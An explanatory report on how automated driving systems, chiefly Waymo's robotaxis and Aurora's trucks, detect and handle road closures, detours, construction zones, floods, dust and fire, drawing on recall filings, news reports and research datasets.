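The closest match to Plan 2614 is near Willcox, Arizona, on the stretch of I-10 that Aurora's trucks use between El Paso and Phoenix. Shortly after midnight one May 3, a tractor-trailer ran off the road, hit a support of the US 191 overpass and caught fire, according to CDLLife, a trucking news site. The driver died and the support buckled. The official westbound detour left I-10 at exit 344 and went through Willcox, then south on Kansas Settlement Road and US 191 to McNeal, west on Davis Road to Tombstone, and north on State Route 80. It was much longer than the detour through Atlantic, and drivers had to begin it in the dark.

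Even a planned closure can require a long detour. The Arizona Trucking Association's *Westbound Interstate 10 east of Tucson to close overnight Nov. 17* describes a 67-mile detour between exits 302 and 281, which are about 21 miles apart on the interstate. The detour could add up to two hours, and the closure was the first of six planned at the same bridge. A truck with advance notice could leave at another time, but one that kept to its usual schedule would have to drive the detour at night, mainly on state highways.

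In Phoenix, by contrast, a truck may not have to leave the freeway network. For one westbound closure of I-10, ADOT's *Expect extended detour during westbound I-10 closure* directs drivers to US 60, Loop 101 and Loop 202, and advises them to allow at least 30 extra minutes. But part of a detour can close too. In May 2022, water on the road closed part of US 60 during a weekend closure of I-10, and ADOT had to revise its detour routes, according to its *Update to detour routes for I-10 closure* (2022).

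A detour in Houston combined highway and local driving. During bridge repairs in February 2026, eastbound drivers on I-10 had to exit to the frontage road, turn left onto Shepherd Drive and left again onto the westbound frontage road, according to Click2Houston's *Eastbound I-10 mainlanes to close overnight this weekend* (2026). They then got back on I-10 heading west and circled round on Loop 610 and I-45. The local part consisted of only two left turns and a few short stretches of road, which an operator could reasonably prepare for.

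Earlier that month, part of eastbound I-10 in Houston suddenly failed. TxDOT's *I-10 East repairs remain ongoing due to roadway failure* lists three suggested alternatives for drivers to choose from: US 90, US 90A and State Highway 225. This is easy for a local driver who knows which of them suits a truck. An ADS would need that information in its map or from the operator's staff. For planned closures, TxDOT's *7.4.3 TCP Miscellaneous Details* requires a signed memorandum that gives the detour's length and physical condition, but nobody can prepare one in advance for a sudden failure.

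### Missing the last exit

All these detours begin at an exit, and a truck may already have passed it when it first detects brake lights ahead. Exits in this part of Iowa are typically three to six miles apart.

Suppose a crash blocks the road *d* miles beyond an exit, and it takes police *T* hours to start turning traffic off there. If *q* vehicles an hour approach at *v* miles an hour, the number that end up trapped is about

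*q* × (*d* / *v* + *T*).

Suppose 800 vehicles an hour are traveling at 65 mph when a crash happens six miles past the exit. Even if police closed the exit at once, about 74 vehicles would already be beyond it. If they took half an hour to close it, the total would be about 470. The response time matters much more here than the distance between exits, and police may take a long time to reach a remote highway.

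In September 2022, in the same county, a truck hit the cable barriers west of Adair and dragged them across the interstate, closing both directions. Traffic stood still for more than six miles while the authorities worked to divert drivers who were not yet caught in it (Hanson, 2022, *Semi strikes cable barrier west of Adair*).

A trapped truck usually has to wait. If the closure is long, police may instead lead vehicles across the median, have them reverse to the last exit, or turn them round and send them back along the empty lanes against the normal direction. All of these are harder for a truck than for a car. The median may be soft or have a cable barrier, a trailer swings out of line in reverse, and turning a tractor-trailer round may take more width than the road has. To drive back along the empty lanes, the ADS would also have to permit wrong-way driving, which it must otherwise never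 do.

In a storm, authorities can sometimes act before a queue forms. When Iowa closed I-35 between Ames and Clear Lake in December 2025, Iowa DOT (2025) said crews would put barriers across the freeway at both ends and lower others at every on-ramp in between. A barrier at an exit is about the clearest instruction a driver can get, and the driver sees it while they can still leave the freeway.

### How human truck drivers cope

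A truck driver who hears of a closure can call the dispatcher, check a navigation device made for trucks, or ask over the radio what drivers farther ahead can see. Iowa publishes closures and planned detours on its 511 traffic service and passes incident data to apps such as Waze, according to Vinton Today. But drivers are supposed to check the 511 app only when parked or have a passenger do it, and most truckers drive alone. The operator of a driverless truck could send the same data straight to the truck, an advantage over a human who is busy driving.

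The driver often just parks. When crashes closed I-80 west of Davenport in December 2025, Iowa DOT's *Portion Interstate 80 closed including entrance ramps* (2025) advised travelers near Iowa City to seek shelter in that city, which had more truck parking. Iowa DOT's *Second update Iowa officials announce additional travel closures and advisories* (2026) reports that the state closed I-80 in both directions from mile 27 to mile 121 in the blizzard of March 15, 2026. That stretch includes exits 60, 54 and 40, so neither detour in Plan 2614 could have returned a truck to an open interstate. A driverless truck that parked in such a storm would be doing what the authorities wanted.

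US rules also generally limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving in a shift. A detour that adds two hours can force a human driver to stop before reaching the destination, while an ADS can keep driving.

Drivers waiting on the highway can still help other people in ways an empty cab cannot. When a blizzard stranded people on I-80 in Wyoming in May 2026, one woman was worried about her father, who had a heart condition. Truckers asked for descriptions of him and his vehicle, and the one parked in front of him offered help, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Watch, Wait, Worry* (2026).

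Human drivers also make serious mistakes on unfamiliar roads. Some truck drivers follow navigation meant for cars, which ignores a truck's height, and hit low bridges. FHWA's reasons for surveying a route before moving an oversize load include the risk that a tall load will hit a bridge and the risk that a train will hit a low trailer stuck on a crossing. Ordinary trucks on an emergency detour rarely get a survey. Good figures for how often these trucks hit bridges are hard to find, so it is not clear how low an ADS's error rate would have to be to beat a human's. Software that had accurate bridge data and always obeyed it should hit fewer bridges than human drivers do.

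Human judgment fails most visibly in bad weather. In March 2025, crashed or stranded vehicles made many Iowa roads impassable, according to Iowa DOT's *Blowing snow continues create hazardous driving conditions and close roads* (2025). Rishika (2025) reports that sections of I-80, Iowa 44, US 6 and US 59, all of which Plan 2614 relies on, were closed at noon on March 5. After another storm, Craig Bargfrede, the state's winter operations director, told the local radio station KJAN that "the roads closed themselves", because so many trucks and other vehicles had got stuck on them. Some of those drivers would have done better to park before the storm arrived.

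## Can a driverless vehicle tell that a road is closed?

Usually it can, but not yet reliably. Driverless vehicles get past well-marked lane closures every day. But Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times in 2026, in some cases past the signs. A barrier across a ramp, like the ones Iowa lowers in a blizzard, clearly shows that the road is closed. Most closures are less obvious, especially in the first minutes after a crash, before anyone has put out cones.

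### How an ADS infers a closure

An ADS has no sensor for "closed". It has to work this out from several cues, any of which may be missing or wrong.

| Cue | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stored HD map | Where the lanes and ramps normally are | Shows the road as open until someone updates it |
| Advance notice | Planned closures and their hours | Crews start early or finish late, and crashes come without notice |
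| Signs and message boards | A closure ahead, often well before it is in view | May refer to another ramp, or may still be standing after the work has ended |
| Cones, barrels and barriers | The edge of the closed area | Have wide gaps, get knocked over, or stand unused at the roadside |
| Emergency vehicles and people directing traffic | A blockage that has no signs yet | May have stopped for something that leaves the lane open |
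| Other traffic | A closure beyond the exit that everyone is taking | May be ordinary congestion, or drivers who are themselves going the wrong way |

An ordinary lane closure is the best-understood case. In *Capability spotlight*, Li (2022), then a software executive at Aurora, divided the handling of one into nine steps for a truck in the right-hand lane. The truck has to detect the signs, recognise that they mean the lane is ending, and slow to the temporary limit. It then decides to move over, finds a gap, changes lanes, and passes the work while watching for people and stray cones. Finally, it decides to move back and speeds up again. The truck recognises the closure in the first two steps, and the other seven depend on them.

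Long before Aurora's trucks ran driverless, they encountered about 40 construction sites a week between Dallas and El Paso, and covered more than 3,500 miles of Texas roadworks in nine months. A truck needs to recognise a closure early, because a vehicle over 50 feet long has to wait for a large gap before it can change lanes. In Aurora's video *Navigating through a construction zone*, the system detects the work from more than 400 metres away, about 14 seconds before a truck travelling at 65 mph would reach it.

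Cones need more interpretation than barriers. The federal manual on traffic control recommends that, along a straight closed lane, the gap between cones in feet be no more than twice the speed limit in mph. With a 65 mph limit, that allows gaps of 130 feet, which is more than enough for a tractor-trailer to pass through. An ADS that only checks for free space will therefore find it in the closed lane. To prevent this, Aurora's software joins the cones into a "blockage region" and treats it as a solid wall.

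An ADS cannot always treat a line of cones as a wall. Cones sometimes stand inside the open lane, and Li describes trucks moving partly out of their lane to get around them. At a crash, an officer may wave traffic through a line of cones. The ADS must determine which side of the cones to drive on, and whether a person directing it through them has the authority to do so.

### When the cues conflict

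At a newly closed ramp, a sign shows that the ramp is closed, but the map and the planned route still show it as open. The vehicle should not trust every closure sign it detects, because closures are rare and detectors make errors.

Suppose a ramp is closed on one approach in a thousand, and the ADS reports a closure sign at 95% of closed ramps and, by mistake, at 0.1% of open ones. In a million approaches, it would report a sign at 950 closed ramps and 999 open ones, so a report is right only about 49% of the time. If it also detects cones across the ramp, and that cue is equally accurate, the probability of a closure rises to 99.9%. This assumes the two detectors err independently, but heavy rain or a large truck just ahead could hide both the sign and the cones.

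The ADS can act without confirming a closure, because entering a closed ramp is worse than skipping an open one. If it is 100 times as bad, the ADS should skip the ramp whenever the chance of a closure is above about 1%. One report of a sign is then enough, and the passenger arrives a few minutes late. The threshold should be higher in the main lanes of a freeway, because the cautious action there may be to brake in fast traffic.

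The planner is the part of the software that makes this choice. A typical planner assigns many possible paths penalties for things such as collision risk, leaving the lane or crossing a line of cones. It then picks the path with the lowest total penalty and starts again with new sensor data. Aurora's planner updates its decisions about ten times a second. Developers rarely publish their penalties, and in some systems a trained neural network does much of the weighing without an explicit list of penalties.

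A vehicle can therefore detect a closure correctly and still make the wrong decision. For example, a car ahead may brake hard while the coned-off lane alongside is empty. If the planner gives a large penalty for getting close to the car and a modest one for crossing the cones, it will steer into the closed lane. That might be right for a second or two if the alternative is a crash, but it is wrong to stay there and accelerate.

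### Waymo's construction-zone recall

According to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The first recorded failures came five months later, and Waymo described them in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

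On April 11, 2026, one Waymo vehicle in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. The work was planned, so in principle Waymo could have known about it before the cars set out. An internal safety committee started reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

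The next failures were on May 18, when seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. A more senior safety board asked for further information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

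Waymo gave two causes, which can occur separately or together:

- **The ADS failed to recognise the construction zone.** In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs at the ramps.
- **The ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.** A car with this fault may detect the cones and cross the line anyway, because the planner treats something else as worse.

For the seven Bay Area vehicles, Waymo listed both causes with "and/or" between them, so it isn't clear how many had each fault. The two faults need different repairs, since more pictures of cones would help with recognition but wouldn't fix a planner that gives cones too little weight. The filing also doesn't name the other hazards. An earlier Waymo recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), also involved a poor response to a detected hazard, a flooded lane.

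NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes cars that may enter a closed zone "and continue driving at speed". Something similar happened to a passenger, Elliot Slade, on Highway 101 in May. His car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), and police followed it. An empty closed lane can look like a clear road, so a system that has missed the cones may have no reason to slow down until it comes to a worker or a machine.

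Waymo's remedy included new software meant to recognise freeway construction zones better and prioritise them more appropriately over other hazards. The software also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned work zones more reliably and gave its remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

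Slowing down for a possible closure is probably the most useful of these changes, since it helps even when the vehicle recognizes the closure late. Changing the planner's priorities is harder to get right, because a planner that never crosses cones could keep the vehicle in the path of a skidding truck when the closed lane is the only way out.

Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. By June 29, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

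### The failures in autumn

Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after a software fix. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones. Waymo's later recall, number 26E086, lists those three incidents and eight others between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles and includes the newer sixth-generation system.

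Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on November 5. If the dates are right, these were presumably among the eight in the federal filing. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. The department banned Waymo from freeways within a week of the Burlingame entries, and Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November.

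By then, Waymo had tried to fix the problem with operational changes in April, new software in June and another update in November. Vehicles still entered closures after each attempt. The failures differed and the fleet was growing, so the later changes may have reduced the rate. Nobody outside the company can tell without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and a fair comparison would need the same figure for them. But Waymo clearly had not found a general solution. Its cars have had similar trouble with stopped school buses. Most of the school bus violations now under investigation came after Waymo said it had deployed a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

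The 13 entries in spring also fell on just three days. When a human driver misreads a set of cones, the next driver may read them correctly, but the cars in a fleet all run much the same software. A layout that confuses one car is therefore likely to confuse the next, and the errors continue until someone intervenes. A freight operator sending a truck down the same interstate every half hour would face a worse version of this problem, but it could warn every following truck as soon as it noticed the first mistake.

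### Crash scenes and police

At a crash, the first sign of a closure may be a patrol car parked across a lane or an officer with a raised hand. Aurora designed its trucks to yield to emergency vehicles autonomously. According to Aurora (2025), the truck requests guidance from a remote assistance specialist at a crash scene or when an emergency vehicle blocks the lane. It follows the specialist's advice only if its automated driving system determines that the action is safe.

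This arrangement is sensible, but the ADS must first recognise that it needs help. A Waymo car that mistook a closed lane for an open one would have had no reason to request it. The ADS can also reject good advice if it has misread the scene, which would probably leave the truck stopped.

Aurora and the police in Frisco, a city north of Dallas, carried out more than 800 road tests with first responders. The company says the tests improved its trucks and helped officers learn to work with them. It did not publish a pass rate or a breakdown of the situations tested, so it is unclear how well the trucks did. In the article that reports these tests, Aurora answered "Yes" when asked whether its system could handle construction zones or detours, but all its examples were of construction zones.

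Waymo's record includes two failures with police. The first involved a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear the road ahead. Rivers reports that on November 6, 2026, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. A traffic break has no cones or signs, and a planner that does not recognise it may treat the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake.

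Waymo filed a separate recall for the other failure on the same day in November as the one for closed lanes. A car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The ADS has to store an instruction to wait, as a person would when a bus passes in front of the officer, and keep applying it until the officer cancels it or it clearly no longer applies. Waymo finished updating its cars to fix the fault on November 6, before it filed the recall.

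Hand signals matter a great deal for trucks on detours such as the one through Atlantic. Diverted trucks go through each junction in a line, so one truck will often hide the person directing traffic from the truck behind it.

### A fatal crash with driver assistance

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed at a roadworks closure on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing three people. Xiaomi published a preliminary account on April 1, which Reuters and other news organisations reported. Crews had closed the car's side of the road and were diverting traffic to the opposite side. The car was traveling at 116 km/h (72 mph) with its driver-assistance system steering and controlling the speed.

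The system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, steering and braking. Between two and four seconds after the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier. Its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

At 116 km/h, a car covers 32 metres a second, so the SU7 was probably no more than 130 metres from the barrier when the warning came. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 120 metres to stop. Even in the best case, the driver would have had almost no room to spare, and would have had to work out where the road now went. The warning came far too late, given that signs and cones normally mark a closure well in advance.

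This crash is only partial evidence about driverless vehicles. Xiaomi designed its system on the assumption that a person would be watching the road and would take over, whereas a driverless truck has to complete the stop by itself. The car, a standard SU7, also had no lidar, and Xiaomi said its automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as cones and water-filled barriers. Waymo's and Aurora's vehicles have lidar and should detect a concrete barrier from much farther away.

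The danger of treating a closure as an obstacle rather than a change in the road still applies. A system that responds only to the barrier has only the last hundred metres or so to react. Better sensors extend that distance, but Waymo's cars had much better sensors and still drove between the cones.

### Tests on recorded work zones

Researchers can measure recognition more systematically on recorded scenes. Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built *ROADWork*, a dataset of work-zone images and video from 18 US cities. They tested general-purpose vision models on it before and after training them further on examples from the dataset.

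The general-purpose models did badly, but the extra training helped a lot. Object detectors gained 32.2 points of average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. Vision-language models (VLMs), which process pictures and text together, struggled to describe work zones, but their descriptions improved by 36.7 points on a standard score after the extra training. Zooming in on each sign before reading it raised text-reading accuracy by 14.2 points.

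Driving through the zone remained harder. Adding information about the roadworks raised the share of predicted paths within half a degree of the correct direction by 8.1 percentage points, to 75.3%. An error of half a degree puts a vehicle about 0.9 metres off course after 100 metres. A car can usually tolerate that, but a wide truck beside a row of cones has less room.

These results suggest that a shortage of examples causes much of the difficulty, which is encouraging for a company whose large fleet is collecting them. But the models used camera images, without the lidar and detailed maps that Waymo and Aurora use. They also did not control a vehicle, so the tests could not show whether a small early error would grow or shrink as the vehicle kept driving.

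In *Work Zones Challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025), Liao and colleagues used the same dataset to test how well mainstream VLMs plan paths through work zones. The models failed in 68% of cases, and the failures fell into eight common patterns. The researchers then turned past failures into rules and planning code, which their system looked up in similar scenes. This cut the average distance between the planned and correct paths to about a third.

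The 68% figure is probably out of date for the best models, which have improved greatly since 2025. But those models are large and slow, and a vehicle needs an answer within a fraction of a second. It may be more realistic to use them for a second opinion while the truck is still several hundred metres from a possible closure, or after it has stopped.

Following detour signs is harder than what either study tested, because a model can read every word correctly and still take the wrong turn. On the detour through Atlantic, a driver has to notice each sign, work out which road it refers to, and remember the instruction until the next sign, which may be miles away. The driver also has to notice when an expected sign is missing.

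### Noticing that the map is wrong

An ADS with an HD map can also detect a closure by checking whether the road still matches the map. Lambert and Hays tested this in *Trust, but Verify* (2021). They searched thousands of hours of recordings from a test fleet in six North American cities and assembled about 1,000 driving scenarios. In about 200 of them, the road had changed since it was mapped, for example with a new crosswalk or repainted lanes.

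Real road changes were too rare to provide enough training examples, so the researchers altered the stored maps instead. They deleted a crosswalk or moved a lane line, then trained a model to detect mismatches between the map and the camera images. The model also detected some real changes, so developers can train such a system without waiting for thousands of roads to change.

A detector that scores well on this dataset could still raise mostly false alarms on the road. Suppose it catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm at 5% of unchanged places. When a fifth of the scenarios contain a change, 82% of its alarms are correct. If only one place in a thousand has changed, which may be closer to the truth on a familiar interstate, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

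Comparing the road with a stored map works better for some closures than for others. The mismatch is large when crews repaint the lanes or move traffic to the other side of the median. But if they close a lane for one night with cones, the paint, signs and barriers on the map may all still be in place, so a detector that checks only those permanent features could miss the closure.

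## How do driverless vehicles handle flooding, smoke and fire?

Driverless cars have handled floods badly so far. In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta, and in November several got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco. Smoke and dust hide the road and everything on it. Any of these hazards can make a road impassable before anyone arrives to close it, so the vehicle may have to decide for itself whether to go on.

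### Why water is hard to judge

Whether a vehicle can get through a flood depends on the water's depth and speed and on the vehicle's height and weight, but cameras and lidar mostly measure the water's surface.

Calm water reflects more light when viewed at a lower angle. A sensor two metres above the road views water 50 metres ahead at just over two degrees, where calm water reflects about 78% of the light. At 10 metres, it reflects about 30%. From a distance, a camera therefore mainly records a reflection of the sky and the buildings beyond. At close range it might capture the road under the water, but floodwater is usually muddy.

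Lidar has a similar difficulty because most of its laser light glances off calm water and doesn't return, leaving a gap in the measurements. Some of the light may hit a parked car beyond the water and return by the same path, and the system then calculates a false point below the road. The gap is a useful sign of water, but a puddle one centimetre deep can leave the same gap as a flood one metre deep.

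Small errors in estimating water depth matter a great deal. For a 2,200 kg car with a flat, watertight underside 4.7 metres long and 1.7 metres wide, each centimetre of water above the underside takes about 80 kg of load off the wheels. The tires then grip less, and the current pushes against more of the car's side. The table roughly estimates the current that would push the car sideways, ignoring the wheels and assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5.

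| Water above the car's underside | Weight still on the wheels | Current that moves the car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1,400 kg | 12 mph |
| 20 cm | 600 kg | 6 mph |
| 25 cm | 200 kg | 3 mph |
| 28 cm | None | The car floats |

An ADS that underestimates the depth of floodwater by 15 cm could therefore classify it as passable when it is deep enough to carry the car away.

A driverless vehicle can estimate the depth of floodwater if its HD map includes the height of the road. Still water has a level surface, so the depth at the bottom of a dip is the height of the water's edge minus the height of the lowest point. If the road descends at 5% and the water begins 10 metres before the lowest point, the water is half a metre deep at that point. Misplacing the edge by two metres changes the estimate by 10 cm. The method fails if the flood has washed away part of the road.

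Other traffic is another clue. If cars ahead are getting through and the water reaches only the bottom of their wheels, the lane is probably passable for a similar car. Many human drivers decide this way, which sometimes leads them to follow a taller vehicle into water too deep for their own.

Shallow water can also be dangerous at highway speed, because a tire may ride up on it and lose contact with the road. A common rule of thumb is that this starts at a speed, in mph, of 10.35 times the square root of the tire pressure in pounds per square inch (psi). That gives about 62 mph for a car tire at 36 psi and 103 mph for a truck tire at 100 psi. Empty trucks can lose contact at much lower speeds than the rule gives, because their tires are lightly loaded.

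### San Antonio and recall 26E026

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed, but drove on. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, the Miami Herald reports, but nobody was hurt.

The car's sensors had detected the water, but the ADS responded wrongly, so better water detection alone would not fix the defect. Waymo described the defect the same way, saying that on higher-speed roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable.

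Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so any explanation is a guess. The planner may have treated the flood as a large puddle and slowed down, which is the right response to an ordinary one. It may also have given too much weight to the danger of stopping in a fast lane, which would explain why the defect concerns higher-speed roads. The car may have had enough room to stop, since a car at 40 mph can do so in a little over 50 metres without braking hard, but the filing doesn't give the distance at which it detected the water.

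Waymo restricted its service the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation with the fifth- or sixth-generation system. Waymo estimated that every one had the defect.

Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the ODD, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It did not correct how the cars responded to water. Waymo applied the remedy to every affected car on April 20.

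NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) described a permanent remedy as still "under development" on May 11. The letter also required Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo filed such a report for the construction-zone recall, with a software remedy, but a later filing for the flood recall is hard to find, so it is unclear whether Waymo has finished a permanent fix.

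Waymo paused its passenger service in San Antonio in late April. SFist (2026) reports that its cars had similar trouble in Austin, where people filmed them stalling after they drove onto flooded streets.

### Atlanta, a month later

The interim remedy depended on Waymo knowing about a flood risk before its cars reached the water. On May 20, 2026, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the National Weather Service issued a flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers took effect.

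Rachael Knudsen, a videographer, was riding in another Waymo that afternoon. Her employer, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), reports that a commute of about 20 minutes took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times:

1. The car tried to pull over for safety and went into a flooded church parking lot. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
2. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked and stopped. It got itself out after five to ten minutes.
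3. Under a bridge, cars in the left lane were getting through easily. The Waymo chose the right lane, where the water was deeper, and an agent had to reverse it out again.

The second case seems different from the one in San Antonio, where the car at least slowed down. Knudsen concluded that the car could not sense the water ahead. That may be right, but the car could also have detected the water and judged it shallow, and a passenger can't tell which. At the bridge, the traffic in the left lane was the kind of clue that would have helped.

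The parking lot is the most worrying of the three for a freight operator because pulling over is supposed to be the safe choice, and here it put the car in the water. Roads usually slope so that rain drains towards the edge, so the shoulder or the lot beside the road may flood before the lanes do. An ADS that needs to stop in heavy rain has to check the stopping place for water as carefully as it checks the road.

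Waymo said that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery, while the storm held up "a handful" of others. The app estimated that roadside help for Knudsen's car would take 54 minutes, and she left instead in an Uber with a human driver, which arrived in about 20 minutes. Her Waymo eventually drove on without a tow.

By the next day, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. In TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, called the pause responsible in the short term. But he said a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather, because everyone else has to. He expected Waymo to need much more data on floods, probably from a lot of driving with people supervising or at the wheel. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later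 reported that service in Atlanta resumed the following week.

Weather warnings also don't help with floods that have other causes, such as a broken water main. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, but Waymo did not answer.

### San Francisco in November

Waymo had more warning of the storm that hit San Francisco on November 18, 2026. It tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, but still had cars out when the streets flooded, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents.

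At about 10:20 that morning, water was spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street and had flooded two of its lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the spouting water and blocked one of the few usable lanes. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, said the car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymos caused traffic jams.

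Another passenger, Edward Frazer, posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay, a trip of a few miles. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many riders were calling at once. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m.

The Oak Street car stopped where it could probably have continued, which is roughly the opposite of the San Antonio car's mistake. If a developer makes its cars more cautious about water, fewer will end up in creeks, but more will block passable lanes. Reducing both errors requires a better estimate of the water's depth. There is no evidence, though, that a change made after April caused the behavior on Oak Street, and Waymo has not published how many flooded streets its cars handled correctly that morning.

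Stopping early was a much safer mistake for the people inside. But a car that blocks the last usable lane can delay an ambulance and may leave its passengers in rising water. Frazer's car seems to have avoided trouble, but it did not complete the trip.

Human drivers also got stuck. At about 10:35, the fire department rescued two people from cars in floodwater at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards. Nobody has published good data on how often robotaxis and human drivers got stuck in the same storm, so it is unclear which did worse.

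Waymo tried to keep a smaller fleet running through the storm on November 18, but five days later it paused its Bay Area service. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on November 23, ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides, when the city was asking people to avoid unnecessary travel. Waymo had also paused service in San Francisco before the recall, for a flash flood warning on December 25, 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

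### Smoke and dust

Sensors detect too little of what is under water. Smoke and dust hide what is behind them by scattering light, which affects both cameras and lidar. Lidar's light is scattered twice, on its way to the object and on its way back. As a rough guide, an object at the limit of human visibility in dust returns only about 0.25% of the laser light it would return in clear air. Lidar may do somewhat better in smoke, because smoke particles are often smaller than the laser's wavelength.

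Thick dust can also reflect enough laser light to look like a solid object. If the software classifies a dust cloud as a wall, the truck may brake hard in front of drivers who can see clearly. Engineers can filter out these false points, for example by using the last reflection of each laser pulse instead of the first, but an overly aggressive filter may also remove the points from a real car inside the cloud.

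Smoke and dust affect radar much less. In most vehicles, its waves are about four millimetres long, far larger than the particles, so they pass through with little loss. However, radar gives a coarser picture than lidar and is less reliable at distinguishing a stationary car or a person on foot from nearby signs, barriers and bridges. In a dust pileup, the truck needs to detect those cars and people.

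An ADS has one real advantage over a human here. It can work out its position from its map, satellite signals and motion sensors, so it may be able to stay in its lane when no one can see the lines. The limit on its speed is how far ahead it can detect an obstacle. Suppose a loaded truck takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second:

| Distance at which the truck detects a stopped car | Highest speed from which it can stop in time |
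|---|---|
| 120 m | 65 mph |
| 50 m | 40 mph |
| 20 m | 24 mph |
| 10 m | 16 mph |

Slowing down creates another danger, because a driver who enters the cloud at 65 mph could hit from behind a truck doing 16 mph. On I-10 near Lordsburg, visibility can vanish within seconds, so this could happen even if the truck responded perfectly.

Arizona advises drivers caught in dust to pull completely off the pavement, stop, and switch off all lights, including the hazard flashers, because other drivers may follow the lights and hit the stopped vehicle. A driverless truck would normally leave its flashers on when it stops at the roadside. Its developer therefore needs a separate rule for dust, and the ADS has to detect when the rule applies.

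Human drivers handle these conditions poorly. In October 2023, smoke from marsh fires mixed with fog over Interstate 55 in Louisiana, and more than 150 vehicles crashed on an elevated stretch of the highway, killing at least seven people. A cautious ADS with good radar might have stopped before hitting anything, but it could not have left the elevated road between exits, and other vehicles could still have hit it.

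### Fire

Flames show up clearly on a camera, especially at night, but lidar measures them poorly because they are mostly hot gas. The ADS also cannot treat a fire simply as an obstacle with a fixed edge. A burning car on the shoulder may leave the next lane physically clear but still be too hot to pass safely, or it may be carrying fuel. A human driver can feel the heat through the window and smell smoke in the cab, but an ADS has to infer the danger from images, or from a thermal camera if it has one.

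Wildfires add the problem of evacuation. During the Palisades fire in Los Angeles in January 2025, drivers trapped in traffic abandoned their cars and fled on foot, and crews used a bulldozer to push the cars aside so that fire engines could get through. A driverless car that stopped because of smoke would have been another obstacle. Stopping might also be the most dangerous choice for a robotaxi's passengers, since the fire is moving and the only safe action may be to keep driving through thin smoke. Always choosing to stop works tolerably well for floods but could be fatal in a wildfire.

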